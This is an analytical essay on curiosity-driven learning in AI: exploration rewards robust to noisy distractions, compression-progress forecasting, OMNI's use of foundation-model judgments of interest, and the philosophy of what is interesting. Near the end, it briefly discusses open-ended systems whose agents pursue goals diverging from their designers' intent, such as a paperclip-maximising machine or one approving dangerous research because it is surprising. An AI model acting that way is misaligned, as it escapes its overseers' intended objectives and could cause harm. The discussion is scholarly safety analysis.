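Hou and colleagues tested their method in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. Without noise, a rival method visited slightly more positions than theirs. Their agent visited more than any rival when one wall showed static (1,434) and when the view changed to a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle (1,340). They also tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and returns random readings. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agents covered,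 averaged over five runs.

| Source of the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, as above | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row shows the remote-control problem again. Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it explored less than disagreement when there was no noise. Its six-point lead in the noisy version is also smaller than the variation between its own runs.

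Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from disagreement, the uncertainty measure that SENSEI borrows from Plan2Explore. They add a correction for redundancy. An agent that plans 15 steps ahead could otherwise collect full reward at every step for the same gap in its knowledge. Their reward for step $t$ of a plan is

$$r_t = \log\big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}\big)$$

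where $K_{tt}$ is the predictors' disagreement at that step and $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the background noise. The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. Suppose that two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and the noise is 1. If the predictors disagree about the steps in unrelated ways, each step earns $\log 5$, or 1.61. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the second earns only $\log(5 - 4^2/5)$, or 0.59.

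This comes close to a formal definition of "more of the same". It treats two situations as alike when they expose the same ignorance, regardless of how they look or how a person would describe them. A second cutlery layout would therefore receive less reward than the first if both appeared in one plan. But the correction doesn't carry over to the next plan, where only training can reduce the reward.

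Joseph and colleagues compared seven methods on twelve tasks, five of which included a random distraction that depended on the agent's actions. In the three noisy grid-world tasks, five methods almost never succeeded. Only the new method and Plan2Explore kept completing them, and the new method succeeded more often. One of the failed methods, which rewards visiting diverse states, had completed the noise-free version of one task about twice as often as the new method. These results support the earlier argument that SENSEI's uncertainty term should still work in the presence of a noisy television.

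Other approaches also seem to handle noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent covered every state of a large grid world that contained a noisy region. However, avoiding the trap completely is harder than escaping it. One method in *Curiosity-Critic* rewarded unfamiliar locations instead of unfamiliar images, and late in training its agent still spent almost half its time in the random part of the world.

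These methods use no human data to decide what is interesting. People's only role is to choose which positions, configurations or completed tasks the tests count. But a pointless place adds as much to a count of places visited as any other, so success on these tests is no evidence that a method can reject trivial variation.

### Forecasting progress instead of measuring it

Herrmann and Schmidhuber see a different weakness in measures of progress. A learner has to choose among tasks before working on them, but it can measure how much it learned from a task only afterwards. They therefore define interestingness as a forecast of compression progress, and ask when past progress is a good basis for that forecast.

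They treat everything the learner encounters as a string of bits. The learner has a compressed record of its past, $B$, and encounters a new object, $o$. The question is how far the combined string $x = Bo$ can be compressed. If $o$ is noise, it adds bits that no program can shorten. If $o$ has a pattern of its own, the learner can compress it separately. The most valuable case is when $o$ and $B$ each help compress the other. For example, a table of tides might become much shorter once the learner connects it with its record of the moon.

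How much $x$ can be compressed depends on how much computation is available. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within $r$ steps. When $r is very small, that program may just contain a copy of $x$. As $r$ grows, shorter programs can finish in time, so $K^r(x)$ stays level or drops. The plot of $K^r(x)$ against $r$ is a runtime profile, and each drop is a discovery that becomes possible with that much computation. Given the profile up to its current budget, a learner needs to predict whether more computation would produce further drops.

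### Reading one profile

The proofs use a related profile that replaces runtime with the complexity of the learner's model. The model is the part of a description that captures regularities, and the rest of the description lists the details the model leaves open. The profile below is an invented example for a string of one million bits.

| Model complexity explored so far | Shortest total description found |
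|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
| 5,000 bits | 600,000 bits |
| 5,500 bits | 600,000 bits |

The learner made one discovery with a model of 1,000 bits and another with a model of 5,000. Since then it has explored models of up to 5,500 bits and found nothing. In the notation of the paper, the last drop was at $\hat m = 5{,}000$, the search has reached $t = 5{,}500$, and the string has length $\hat n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The difference $t - \hat m$, here 500, is the stagnation length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that

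$$P(\text{further drop}) = 2^{-(t - \hat m) + O(\log \hat n)}$$

Each further bit of stagnation therefore halves the chance of another discovery. The term $O(\log \hat n)$ is a correction, which in this example is an unknown multiple of about 20 bits. At $t = 5{,}010$, just after the last discovery, the correction could outweigh the stagnation, so the formula gives no useful estimate. By $t = 5{,}500$, the stagnation outweighs the correction unless the multiple is very large.

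The size of past discoveries hardly affects the forecast, which would be almost the same if the second drop had saved 20,000 bits instead of 200,000. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that practical methods often rely mainly on the size of recent progress instead, and cite the work of Kanitscheider and colleagues as an example.

### What the learner assumes about the world

A forecast also needs a prior, an assumption about which strings are likely. The paper compares three. The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, as if a monkey had typed them. The algorithmic prior treats strings as the outputs of programs the monkey typed, which makes strings with short descriptions more likely. The speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

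The choice of prior greatly affects how much the learner can expect to save. If the string in the example does have another drop ahead, the expected saving is about two bits under the length prior and roughly 297,000 bits under the algorithmic prior, which puts the expected final length halfway between 600,000 and 5,500 bits. The algorithmic prior also makes the drop itself more likely, by a factor of about $\hat k - t$, where $\hat k$ is the length of the shortest description so far. In this example, that factor is almost 600,000.

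But 600,000 is only about $2^{19}$, so 19 more bits of stagnation cancel this advantage. The exponential fall is the same under both priors. The speed prior puts the chance of another drop even lower, near zero, because the learner would already have found any quick way to compress the string.

None of this reasoning draws on human preferences, but the choice of prior does not come from the learner's experience either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that their priors give too little weight to past discoveries in some real subjects. Biology and the weather seem to have regularities at every level of detail, so a long history of discoveries there should count for more than the date of the last one. They have not yet found a prior that weighs discoveries this way.

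### Three very small computers

A practical problem with the theory is that converting model complexity into runtime requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the runtimes in the theory are physically impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore looked for the same pattern in three simple systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation. A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. This came to about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems,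 34 million for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck.

Many outputs came from more than one program. If a program of 11 symbols produces an output in 50 steps and another of 9 symbols produces it in 8,000, the output's profile drops from 11 to 9 at step 8,000. The researchers used these profiles to calculate how much compression remained, on average, after a given number of steps without progress.

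In all three systems, the expected remaining progress shrank as stagnation lengthened, and the algorithmic prior gave higher estimates than the length prior. The speed prior gave higher estimates than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where even the fastest programs need some time to get started.

The pattern therefore appears at runtimes practical on real computers. However, the programs were tiny, and the experiment found the best descriptions by exhaustive search. No agent used the forecast to choose what to learn, so it is unknown whether doing so would help an agent learn more than following ordinary learning progress.

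### The case against asking a language model

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but they doubt that it will generalise. In their view, it effectively selects tasks by the question "What would a human want to learn next?", and a task that teaches a human may not teach a machine. Adding two long numbers is tedious for anyone who knows the method, but a neural network may need thousands of examples before it can handle longer numbers than it has seen. Similarly, practising for the goal of 64 pieces of wood in Craftax looks repetitive to a person, but it gave agents the steps they needed.

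They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could still learn, because it judges data by an external rule of thumb rather than by the limits of its own ability to compress. In fields that people have not explored, human writing may also offer little help in telling a promising direction from a dead end.

The objection about learnability has limited force against OMNI, which measures learning progress to find what the agent can learn. It applies more directly to OMNI-EPIC, whose generator has to predict what the robot could learn next. But the robot still learned most of the proposed tasks when the generator received a record of earlier successes and failures, so a model may not need insight into the learner beyond that record. The objection about unexplored fields is harder to answer, because people had built every environment in these experiments and could easily describe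 it.

### Would the forecast reject cutlery?

If the learner is good enough, the forecast should eventually filter out trivial variation. As with compression progress, a learner that has found a compact general description of cutlery gains little from another layout. The period of stagnation then grows longer and the expected progress falls, without anyone having to label the task boring.

A learner that has not found the general description may instead discover one small regularity about stacked spoons, then another about forks balanced on glasses. Each discovery resets the stagnation length to zero. The forecast depends on when the last discovery came and hardly on its size, so frequent small discoveries keep cutlery near the top of the list.

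The same rule could lead the learner to abandon a deeper subject. If the learner made a huge discovery about heat some time ago and has found nothing since, but made a tiny discovery about cutlery a moment ago, the forecast favours cutlery, all else being equal. A measure based on the size of progress might lead to the better choice, if it covered a long enough period to include the discovery about heat.

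The theorem also concerns a single string, whereas trivial variation is a stream of new ones. Each new layout creates a new combined string with its own profile, and the learner has to decide whether to start on it before seeing any of that profile. It would need a way to recognise the new layout as part of a family it has already exhausted.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber partly anticipate this. They suggest that a mature learner would develop expectations about different kinds of material. For example, it might expect steady progress on a mathematical proof and an early plateau on a noisy recording. The learner could form these expectations from its own history, which would keep the method free of human judgment, or get them from a language model such as OMNI's judge. The experiments included no trivial tasks, so they don't settle the argument either way. A direct test would be to run an agent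 guided by the forecast on the Crafter task list, including its 90 numerical repeats.

### Who counts as the observer?

An influential definition of open-endedness also makes interest depend on the learner. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues call a system open-ended relative to an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to that observer. This excludes random noise, which is not learnable, and endless repetition, which is not novel.

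The definition allows a non-human observer, but it needs a measure of how well the observer predicts what comes next, and choosing that measure can bring human judgment back in. If a one-centimetre error in a fork's position counts as much as an error about whether water boils, new layouts may keep seeming novel. To exclude them, someone has to decide that small errors in position matter less.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) searches automatically for a formula for interestingness. A language model writes small programs that score how interesting a mathematical object is, and an evolutionary process keeps and combines the better ones. Anyone can inspect the resulting formula, so it is easier to analyse than a language model's judgment. But human mathematics still influences the formula through the language model that writes the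 programs.

GLANCE, the method in *What You Think is What You See* that rewards a vision-language model for errors in its written predictions, also depends on human data. A prediction might be that a purple cube will end up on a green one. A small network, the projector, translates the model's internal representation of this prediction into the form that an image encoder uses. If $\hat y$ is the translated prediction and $y$ is the encoding of what the agent then sees, the reward is proportional to

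$$\left\lVert \frac{\hat y}{\lVert \hat y \rVert} - \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The language model's weights stay frozen in this part of the training, so the concepts in which it predicts come from human data even though no person or model rates the outcome.

When the agent was otherwise rewarded only for completing tasks, adding this curiosity raised its success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 61% to 74%, and its average score across five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.80. People set the goals for these tasks, so the results show that curiosity helped the agent reach given goals, but not whether it would help the agent choose worthwhile ones.

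The projector often learned to match predictions to images so quickly that the reward vanished while the agent still had much to learn. The remedy is to reset the projector to random values whenever its error stops changing. Under Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory, the agent should do the opposite and lose interest after a long stagnation. A reset makes familiar situations surprising again whether or not the agent can still learn from them. Because the reward is a form of prediction error, random images could also keep it high.

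### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

If simple formulas captured what drives human curiosity, a machine might not need to learn it from human writing. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for such formulas. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to 12 play a version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without a goal or a visible score. They also trained agents for a million steps each, rewarding some for visiting diverse states and others for reaching unfamiliar ones.

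Adults explored further than the children on four of five measures and further than both kinds of curious agent on all five. The measures included the number of achievements unlocked, such as making a pickaxe, and the share of the map visited. The agents rewarded for unfamiliar states did about as well as the children except in how much of the map they visited. The comparison is uneven because the agents had far more time in the game but no previous experience of anything.

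The team then calculated three quantities from each player's actions. Entropy measures how diverse the visited states are. Information gain rewards actions that the player has rarely tried in a given state: the first attempt earns $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the tenth about 0.10. Empowerment measures control, as the largest amount of information that the choice of action $A$ can carry about the next state $S'$:

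$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Empowerment is two bits if four actions reliably lead to four different results, and zero if every action leads to the same result. It is also zero for a television that changes channel at random whatever the agent does, so empowerment has some protection against noise.

Adults who unlocked more achievements scored higher on all three quantities. Among children, achievements correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. The team suggests that children try as many things as adults but have a poorer idea of what will work. This contrast is uncertain because an earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), reported no significant correlation between achievements and information gain for adults either, using groups of the same size.

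The correlations are also weak evidence about motives. The team's description of a state includes what the player is carrying, so a player who makes more tools automatically enters more kinds of state, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it should rise for the same reason. Players who unlocked achievements would therefore tend to score well on both measures, whatever their motives.

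Children who said their goals aloud more often, such as "I need meat!", also unlocked more achievements per game. The correlation was 0.8, but it comes from only ten children, and those who were more absorbed in the game may simply have talked more about what they wanted. If the link is real, formulas that don't include goals leave out part of how children explore.

The calculation also depended on human judgment. To make the quantities meaningful, Lidayan and colleagues reduced each state to the object in front of the player, the items carried and any improvement in health or supplies. They left out movement and details such as the exact position of trees, which they considered meaningless variation. The agents trained to seek diverse states instead measured diversity in a representation they had learned themselves. When the team measured entropy with its own description of states, these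 agents scored lowest of all the trained agents, although their reward was meant to increase entropy.

Empowerment depends on the description in the same way. A robot that can reliably place a fork in any of eight positions has three bits of control, while one that can only turn a kettle on or off has one. The fork therefore scores higher unless someone decides to count its eight positions as a single state. The team suggests that agents might learn to ignore such details by keeping only the features of a situation that best predict other features and are easiest to predict from them. That would remove the need for a hand-made description, but a fork's position is easy to predict, so the agent might well keep it.

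## Does the repair work only by importing human judgments of what is worth doing?

Even measures of curiosity that use no foundation model tend to depend on someone's decision about which differences matter, such as whether a fork in eight positions counts as eight states or one. This suggests that curiosity leads somewhere worthwhile only when people supply their own sense of what is worth doing. In steps, the argument is:

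1. A learner that follows curiosity alone, as some formula defines it, ends up in degenerate attractors.
2. A foundation model's judgments of interest keep the learner out of them.
3. Those judgments come from people, through the model's training data and the designers' instructions.
4. The judgments work because they express human values, which a learner without human influence would not share.
5. The good results therefore come from human values, and curiosity without them would produce little of worth.

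If this is right, it counts against anyone who would value curiosity, or the complexity it creates, without reference to human interests.

### Does curiosity degenerate without help?

Each curiosity formula fails in particular environments. Prediction error fails in front of the television, and novelty search failed once the maze lost its outer walls. Agents guided by learning progress ignore static, and in Crafter trivial variation slowed their learning without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. Agents guided by learning progress alone learned 55 of the 105 possible tasks, including nine of the 15 that the team considered interesting. Agents that practised random tasks learned four. Adding the language model to learning progress raised the total to 82 tasks, including 14 of the interesting ones, so it improved a method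 that already worked.

Biological evolution is a harder case for the argument. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, which seem to have nothing to do with intelligence, yet it produced human beings. The human judgments that OMNI borrows therefore came from a process that no human judgment guided.

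A defender of the argument can answer that evolution is not curiosity, that it had billions of years and a whole planet, and that it might not produce anything similar again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not arise if evolution started over. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the evidence from isolated continents, traits that evolved more than once and laboratory evolution does not settle whether it would. Evolution therefore shows that an open-ended process can produce something people value without being guided by humans, but not that this is likely.

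A foundation model's judgments are also not always needed to keep learners out of degenerate attractors, and they can create new ones. In Crafter, sentence embeddings could remove the numerical repeats, and the learnability score made the language model's filter unnecessary. In SENSEI, the model's judgment drew the agent to the chest, which the agent would not open.

### Where people enter

People clearly shaped the judgments, and training data is only one of the ways they did so.

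| Human input | Example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People's writing about what interests or bores them | What seems similar, useful or dull |
| Stated goal | OMNI's BabyAI prompt asks for skills that would help with new requests or in other environments | What the learning is for |
| Prompt examples | OMNI's Crafter prompt marks further quantities of a mastered item as uninteresting | What counts as the same task |
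| Hand-tuned rubrics | The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play penalizes flaws that the team had noticed | What disqualifies a task |
| Seed tasks | OMNI-EPIC starts with a bridge, stairs and a ball | Where the search begins |
| Simulators | OMNI's kitchen records whether food is sliced or cooked | Which differences a task can mention |
| Evaluation labels | The OMNI team dropped Crafter's survival tasks and labelled the other 15 interesting | What counts as success |

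Designers can remove some of these inputs with little loss in performance. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 no worked examples in the kitchen because their tests suggested it did not need them. Agents using GPT-4's suggestions learned 13 tasks there, compared with two for learning progress and none for random selection. However, this gap is weak evidence about taste. The two baselines drew on random sequences of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard, whereas GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife. The team also tested each method only on the tasks that method had selected, which gave an advantage to methods that proposed easier tasks.

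The simulator is much harder to do without. Its kitchen contains 43 kinds of object and describes their state with 11 properties, including whether something is open, dirty, broken or full of liquid. It can record that a fork is in a drawer, but not where in the drawer it lies. Rearranging silverware, Zhang and colleagues' example of a pointless pursuit, is therefore almost impossible to express as a task. The simulator's builders had already left out most of the differences that people don't care about.

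### Human origin and human content

Showing that judgments came from people does not show that only people would make them. A child might learn from the same parent that 7 is a prime number and that forks go to the left of the plate. Any competent mathematician would agree about 7, human or not, while the rule about forks is a local custom. Three claims are therefore easy to confuse:

- *Human origin*: the judgments came from people.
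- *Human-specific content*: they reflect concerns peculiar to people, which other learners would have no reason to share.
- *General content*: they came from people, but they pick out what any capable learner would find worth learning.

The inventory shows that the content came from humans, but content that came from humans may or may not be specific to them. The import argument holds only if at least the part of the content that makes the repair work is specific to humans.

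Some of the model's sense of what is interesting may be general, because the labels helped a learner that was not human. OMNI's Crafter agents had not been trained on text, yet steering them away from the numerical repeats raised the number of repeats they learned from about 46 to about 68. Labels that reflected only human taste should not have had that effect. But people designed Crafter, including the way its skills build on one another, so human choices may have entered through the environment instead.

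The worked examples in OMNI's prompts also contain little that is specifically human, since they follow rules that a short program could apply. In all three Crafter examples, a task is uninteresting if it has the same action and object as something the agent does well, whatever the quantity. An agent that can place three stones gains nothing from placing two, but it could still gain from collecting stone. In BabyAI, a task is interesting if it includes a type of instruction that none of the mastered tasks contain.

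Other judgments are specific to people. OMNI-EPIC's second check accepts a task if it is fun to watch or useful to people, and a learner with no human audience would have no reason to care about either. Human judgments can also be wrong for a particular learner. For example, OMNI's rule about repeats would have been wrong for the agents gathering 64 pieces of wood in Craftax.

Agreement between people doesn't show that what they agree on is general rather than specific to humans, because all people might share the same bias. Gangloff found that mathematicians largely agree in their choices of theorems. He describes agreement within one culture as intersubjective and considers it more objective the further it extends. Weights that he fitted to theorems in Mathlib were also tested on a list of famous theorems in Metamath, a library with a different logic and community. They ranked a listed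 theorem above an unlisted one 77% of the time, almost as often as weights fitted to Metamath itself (78%). But the Mathlib weights did worse than chance on results that have names other than a person's, most of which are elementary laws such as the commutative law, ranking them above other results only 42% of the time.

In both libraries, famous theorems tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements and that rest on long chains of earlier results. A program can measure both properties without human input. The comparison covers only human communities, so we don't know whether non-human mathematicians would also value such theorems.

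### Would another mind care about novelty?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that the human attachment to novelty is found only in people and minds much like theirs. His 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software in Peer's mind gives him a new passion at random intervals. Before the table legs, he was devoted to mathematics and proved important new results in group theory. Yudkowsky considers an activity novel only while it teaches insights the person did not already have, so by his standard another table leg is boring, however much Peer enjoys it.

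This standard is close to that of Schmidhuber, who also thinks something stops being interesting when there is nothing left in it to learn. But Schmidhuber offers compression progress as a general account of curiosity that could apply to any learner, in art and science alike. Yudkowsky thinks people want a steady supply of new insight for its own sake, whereas most possible minds would want it only as a means to something else. He believes evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, and that people then came to value variety even when it serves no further purpose.

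His example of a different mind is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would look for better methods while the search paid off and then repeat the best one. A simple model shows why. Suppose an experiment costs $c$ paperclips and has a probability $p$ of finding a method that makes $\delta$ more paperclips each time the machine uses it. If the machine will use its method $T$ more times, the experiment is worthwhile when

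$$p\,\delta\,T > c$$

Suppose an experiment means making five fewer paperclips but has a 1% chance of finding an improvement that adds one paperclip per use. With 1,000 uses left, the expected gain is ten paperclips, so the machine should experiment. With 400 left, the expected gain is four, so it should stop. Improvements also tend to become less likely as the machine finds the easy ones. Once the expected gain falls below five, the calculation gives the machine no reason to vary its work.

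Yudkowsky considers boredom essential to human values, along with sympathy and consciousness. He thinks these values have many separate parts, and that losing even one could remove most of what would make the future worth having. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the most exciting possible experience and fill the universe with copies of it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, applies this reasoning to AI and disputes that a sufficiently intelligent system would inevitably value novelty, variety and creativity.

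The best reply is that some form of boredom would be useful to almost any agent. An agent that never gives up on a failing approach will do badly whatever its goal, so a robot that drills for water should abandon dry sites even if nobody designed it to get bored. An agent with a long future in a complicated world might have reason to explore for a very long time, and its behaviour could look much like curiosity.

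But boredom of this kind ends only unproductive repetition. The robot has no reason to leave a well that keeps yielding water, and an agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a noisy television that keeps producing it. More intelligence would not make the agent leave, because watching the television is the best way to get its reward. Yudkowsky's position fits this failure well. However, the agent's designers chose its reward, so the example shows that such agents are possible, but not that most agents would be like them.

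### Could compression define sameness?

Yudkowsky also argues that minds with different values could disagree about what counts as repetition, and so about which variations are trivial. To a person, playing one level of a video game forever would be monotonous even if the colours changed slightly each time. Creatures with a finer sense of difference might find each version new. Others with a much stricter standard for novelty might study a day in one human life and see no reason to look at another.

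Schmidhuber's theory handles the example of the colours well. Suppose a level takes 50,000 bits to describe, and a learner at first needs another 50,000 for a recoloured copy. When it discovers that the copy is the old level with one colour changed, it needs only perhaps 50 bits for the copy, so it has made nearly 50,000 bits of progress. If it can apply the same rule to a third version, it needs only 50 bits from the start and has almost no progress left to make. The theory therefore explains why further recolouring becomes dull without appealing to human preferences, though, as with the cutlery, the learner has to be able to find the rule.

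The theory is less helpful for choosing between subjects that both have plenty left to discover. A capable learner might invent formal games with ever richer rules and make steady progress on them without learning anything about disease or the weather. Schmidhuber could reply that much of pure mathematics looks like this to an outsider, yet people admire it. Gangloff's view of mathematics gives this reply some support. He argues that pure mathematics aims to find a minimal framework from which existing mathematics can be rebuilt, rather than to record every truth, which a machine could do. A result is interesting if it belongs in that framework. This is close to compression, although the mathematics to be rebuilt is what people have chosen to do so far.

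Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a task that teaches a person may not teach a machine, but they allow that general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually come to share a conception of what is interesting. Some human judgments would then apply to any general intelligence, not only to humans. But they think nobody can assume that current language models already have such a conception. Their position therefore supports the hope that curiosity can do without human taste, but casts doubt on whether OMNI is evidence that it can.

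### What makes a question interesting?

In *What Is Interesting?*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm (2011) asks why the physics studied at CERN seems more worth knowing than the number of grains of sand in a random patch of the Sahara. Both questions have true answers, and neither answer has to be useful. Curiosity alone does not explain the difference, because someone can be desperate to remember who sang a familiar song even though the question is not interesting.

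Grimm suggests that much of what people find interesting comes from three basic questions: what is there, how does it work, and how did it get to be that way? The first question is about what kinds of things exist, not every individual thing. A random patch of sand is not a kind of thing, so we learn nothing about how the world divides up by counting its grains. Fireflies fascinate people because they blur the division people take for granted between living things and things that light up.

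He then traces the other two questions back to how things work, meaning how parts of the world depend on one another. Kinds matter because they differ in what they can cause, and a thing's history matters because its present state depends on it. This gives a reason, which a learning curve cannot provide, to rank boiling water above a ninth napkin fold. Boiling water shows how heat changes a substance, while the ninth fold may reveal no dependence that the first eight did not.

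But Grimm thinks a fourth question, how to live, is more basic still. People follow celebrities partly because their lives show whether money and fame make anyone happy. People want to know how the world works because they cannot bring about a good life without knowing what their actions will cause. In his account, a topic is interesting because of some special connection to human well-being.

This account supports both sides of the import argument. Almost any agent with goals needs to know what its actions will cause, so interest in how things work should extend well beyond people. But the question of how to live has different answers for different creatures, and an agent without well-being may have no use for it. A language model trained on human writing presumably picks up both kinds of interest, and OMNI does not separate them.

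Grimm raises several difficulties himself. One is that a child can love solar eclipses, an interest that has nothing to do with controlling the environment. One answer is that an interest that began as useful can spread beyond its original purpose, much as the habit of saving useful objects can lead to stamp collecting. Another is that understanding the world may be part of living well. Grimm has no good answer to why the source of one's next meal, which matters greatly to well-being, is not an interesting topic. This problem matters for OMNI because Zhang and colleagues define an interesting task as roughly one that is both worthwhile and sufficiently new. By that definition, an essential routine task is boring, even if it is the most important thing a household robot does.

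Grimm proposes that questions can be objectively interesting, while interest in particular things depends on what a person already expects. In his view, someone who does not care what the universe contains is missing something, but someone who is unmoved by fireflies may not be. If nearly all animals glowed, the housefly would be surprising because it doesn't. He admits that the Big Bang does not fit this division neatly, because it is both an event and a topic.

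The psychologists Paul Silvia and Todd Kashdan, whom Grimm quotes, reject the idea that things are objectively interesting, because people differ so much in what holds their attention. Erraticus' *An Experience is Interesting the World Is Not* (2018) also says that interest arises between the person and the activity, from a combination of expectations, desires, beliefs and curiosity. If that is right, judging what is interesting requires knowing about the learner as well as the task. OMNI's model receives the agent's success rates, which describe part of the learner, but the agent has no likes or expectations for the model to use, so the model relies instead on the desires people have expressed in their writing.

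### When nothing needs doing

A future without practical problems would show whether interest has value beyond its usefulness. Bostrom (2024) imagines such a future in *Deep Utopia*, where advanced technology makes human effort unnecessary, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Nobody would need curiosity to cure diseases or build better machines. If a life of discovery were still better than a life of table legs, it would be better for some reason other than its usefulness.

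According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one purpose that Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers for people in this position is to make the universe more interesting. A *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on GreaterWrong reports that Bostrom also devotes many pages to whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting.

Opportunities could run out in this way only if interestingness is more than a feeling, because people with enough control over their brains could make themselves feel fascinated by anything, even the same grain of sand every day. Another *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, therefore raises a different problem, that people might feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong". Peer's delight in table legs would be an example. People who think he is missing something agree with Grimm that interest can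 be mistaken.

A defender of Peer could argue that nobody is worse off, since he is happy, harms nobody and is truly enthusiastic while each passion lasts. Perhaps the sense that he is wasting his life only reflects the values of people who still have problems to solve. The objectivist can answer that Peer proved theorems before the software changed his passion, and that he might regret the change if he could compare the two lives without the software's influence. But that answer relies on what Peer would prefer, so it does not establish a standard that holds for every mind.

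The dispute affects how to understand a foundation model's judgments. If some things are objectively worth finding out, human writing contains fallible evidence about which ones, and a model could learn from it much as it learns physics. If interest depends only on how each mind responds, the model can learn only how people respond.

### Interesting and good

Even a perfect model of human interest would not be a model of what people think is good, because people also find bad things interesting. They read about shipwrecks and murders, and a scientist may find a new disease fascinating while hoping that nobody catches it. Bad events can be interesting because they teach people something. Grimm suspects that celebrities' divorces attract more attention than their lasting marriages because divorces show more dramatically that fame and money do not guarantee happiness.

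*God Mode Is Boring*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same distinction by comparing imaginary worlds. One is a small island with a rich culture, where people are healthy, educated and well cared for. The essay rates it highly for both well-being and interest. Another resembles *Game of Thrones* spread across a galaxy, with trillions of people, rival dynasties, wars and great art, but also slavery and misery. The essay describes this world as interesting but bad to live in. A judge that scored worlds only for interest might prefer it to a contented society where little happens.

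Even if OMNI imports human judgments of what is interesting, it does not follow that it imports human values. OMNI borrows a sense of what is new and worth learning, which is only one part of what people care about. For example, a task can pass OMNI-EPIC's check just by being surprising. This is harmless in a simulator with a small robot, but a system that chose research projects the same way could approve a dangerous one because it was surprising.

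### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues, two of whom later worked on OMNI, examine this danger for open-ended systems in general. They distinguish three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including that the system does no harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards or selects. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

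In most machine learning, the explicit incentive directly translates the objective, such as accuracy for a system that classifies images. In an open-ended system, the incentive is often a guess about which pressures will lead to something valuable. A foundation model's judgments may improve that guess, but they do not determine what the trained agents will pursue, which can differ greatly from what the incentive rewards. For example, evolution selected for reproduction, yet people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

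Ecoffet and colleagues see the gap as a possible benefit as well as a danger. Evolution favoured reason because it helped people survive, but people have also used it to question their own desires and pursue love, justice and knowledge. They write that "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from people going beyond what evolution selected for. An open-ended system might likewise go beyond its designers' judgments. But they also accept that a powerful system could understand that its goal was trivial and pursue it anyway, like the paperclip machine. The human example shows that going beyond an original incentive is possible, but not that it is typical or that the result would be good.

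They illustrate the difficulty with two societies trying to develop a new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share. The controlled society may discover too little, while the free one may discover and publish better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons. Human judgments of what is interesting would not resolve this conflict, because many scientists would find the dangerous discoveries interesting.

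Later work raises similar concerns. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) lists the main risks as unpredictable future products, the trade-off between creativity and control, and the difficulty of aligning open-ended systems with human values. It calls for oversight that adapts as the system changes. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* argues that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough on their own. Both treat alignment with human values as an unsolved problem in open-ended systems, which suggests that asking for interesting tasks does not already supply those values.

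### Valuing curiosity in place of human interests

Someone who would welcome a future of curious and complex minds, whatever became of human interests, must defend the prediction that such minds would keep discovering things and not settle into something like table legs. They must also defend the judgment that these discoveries would be valuable even if no human benefited. The experiments bear mainly on the prediction, and they give some reason to doubt it, because simple forms of curiosity can fail badly and the successful systems relied on people in several ways.

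The experiments also make it harder to say what is valuable about curiosity. If curiosity means a high score on a formula, then a universe full of agents watching static could count as a great success, which few people who value curiosity would accept. If they mean real discovery instead, they have to explain how a discovery differs from yet another way to arrange cutlery. If their explanation appeals to what people find worthwhile, it relies on human judgment again.

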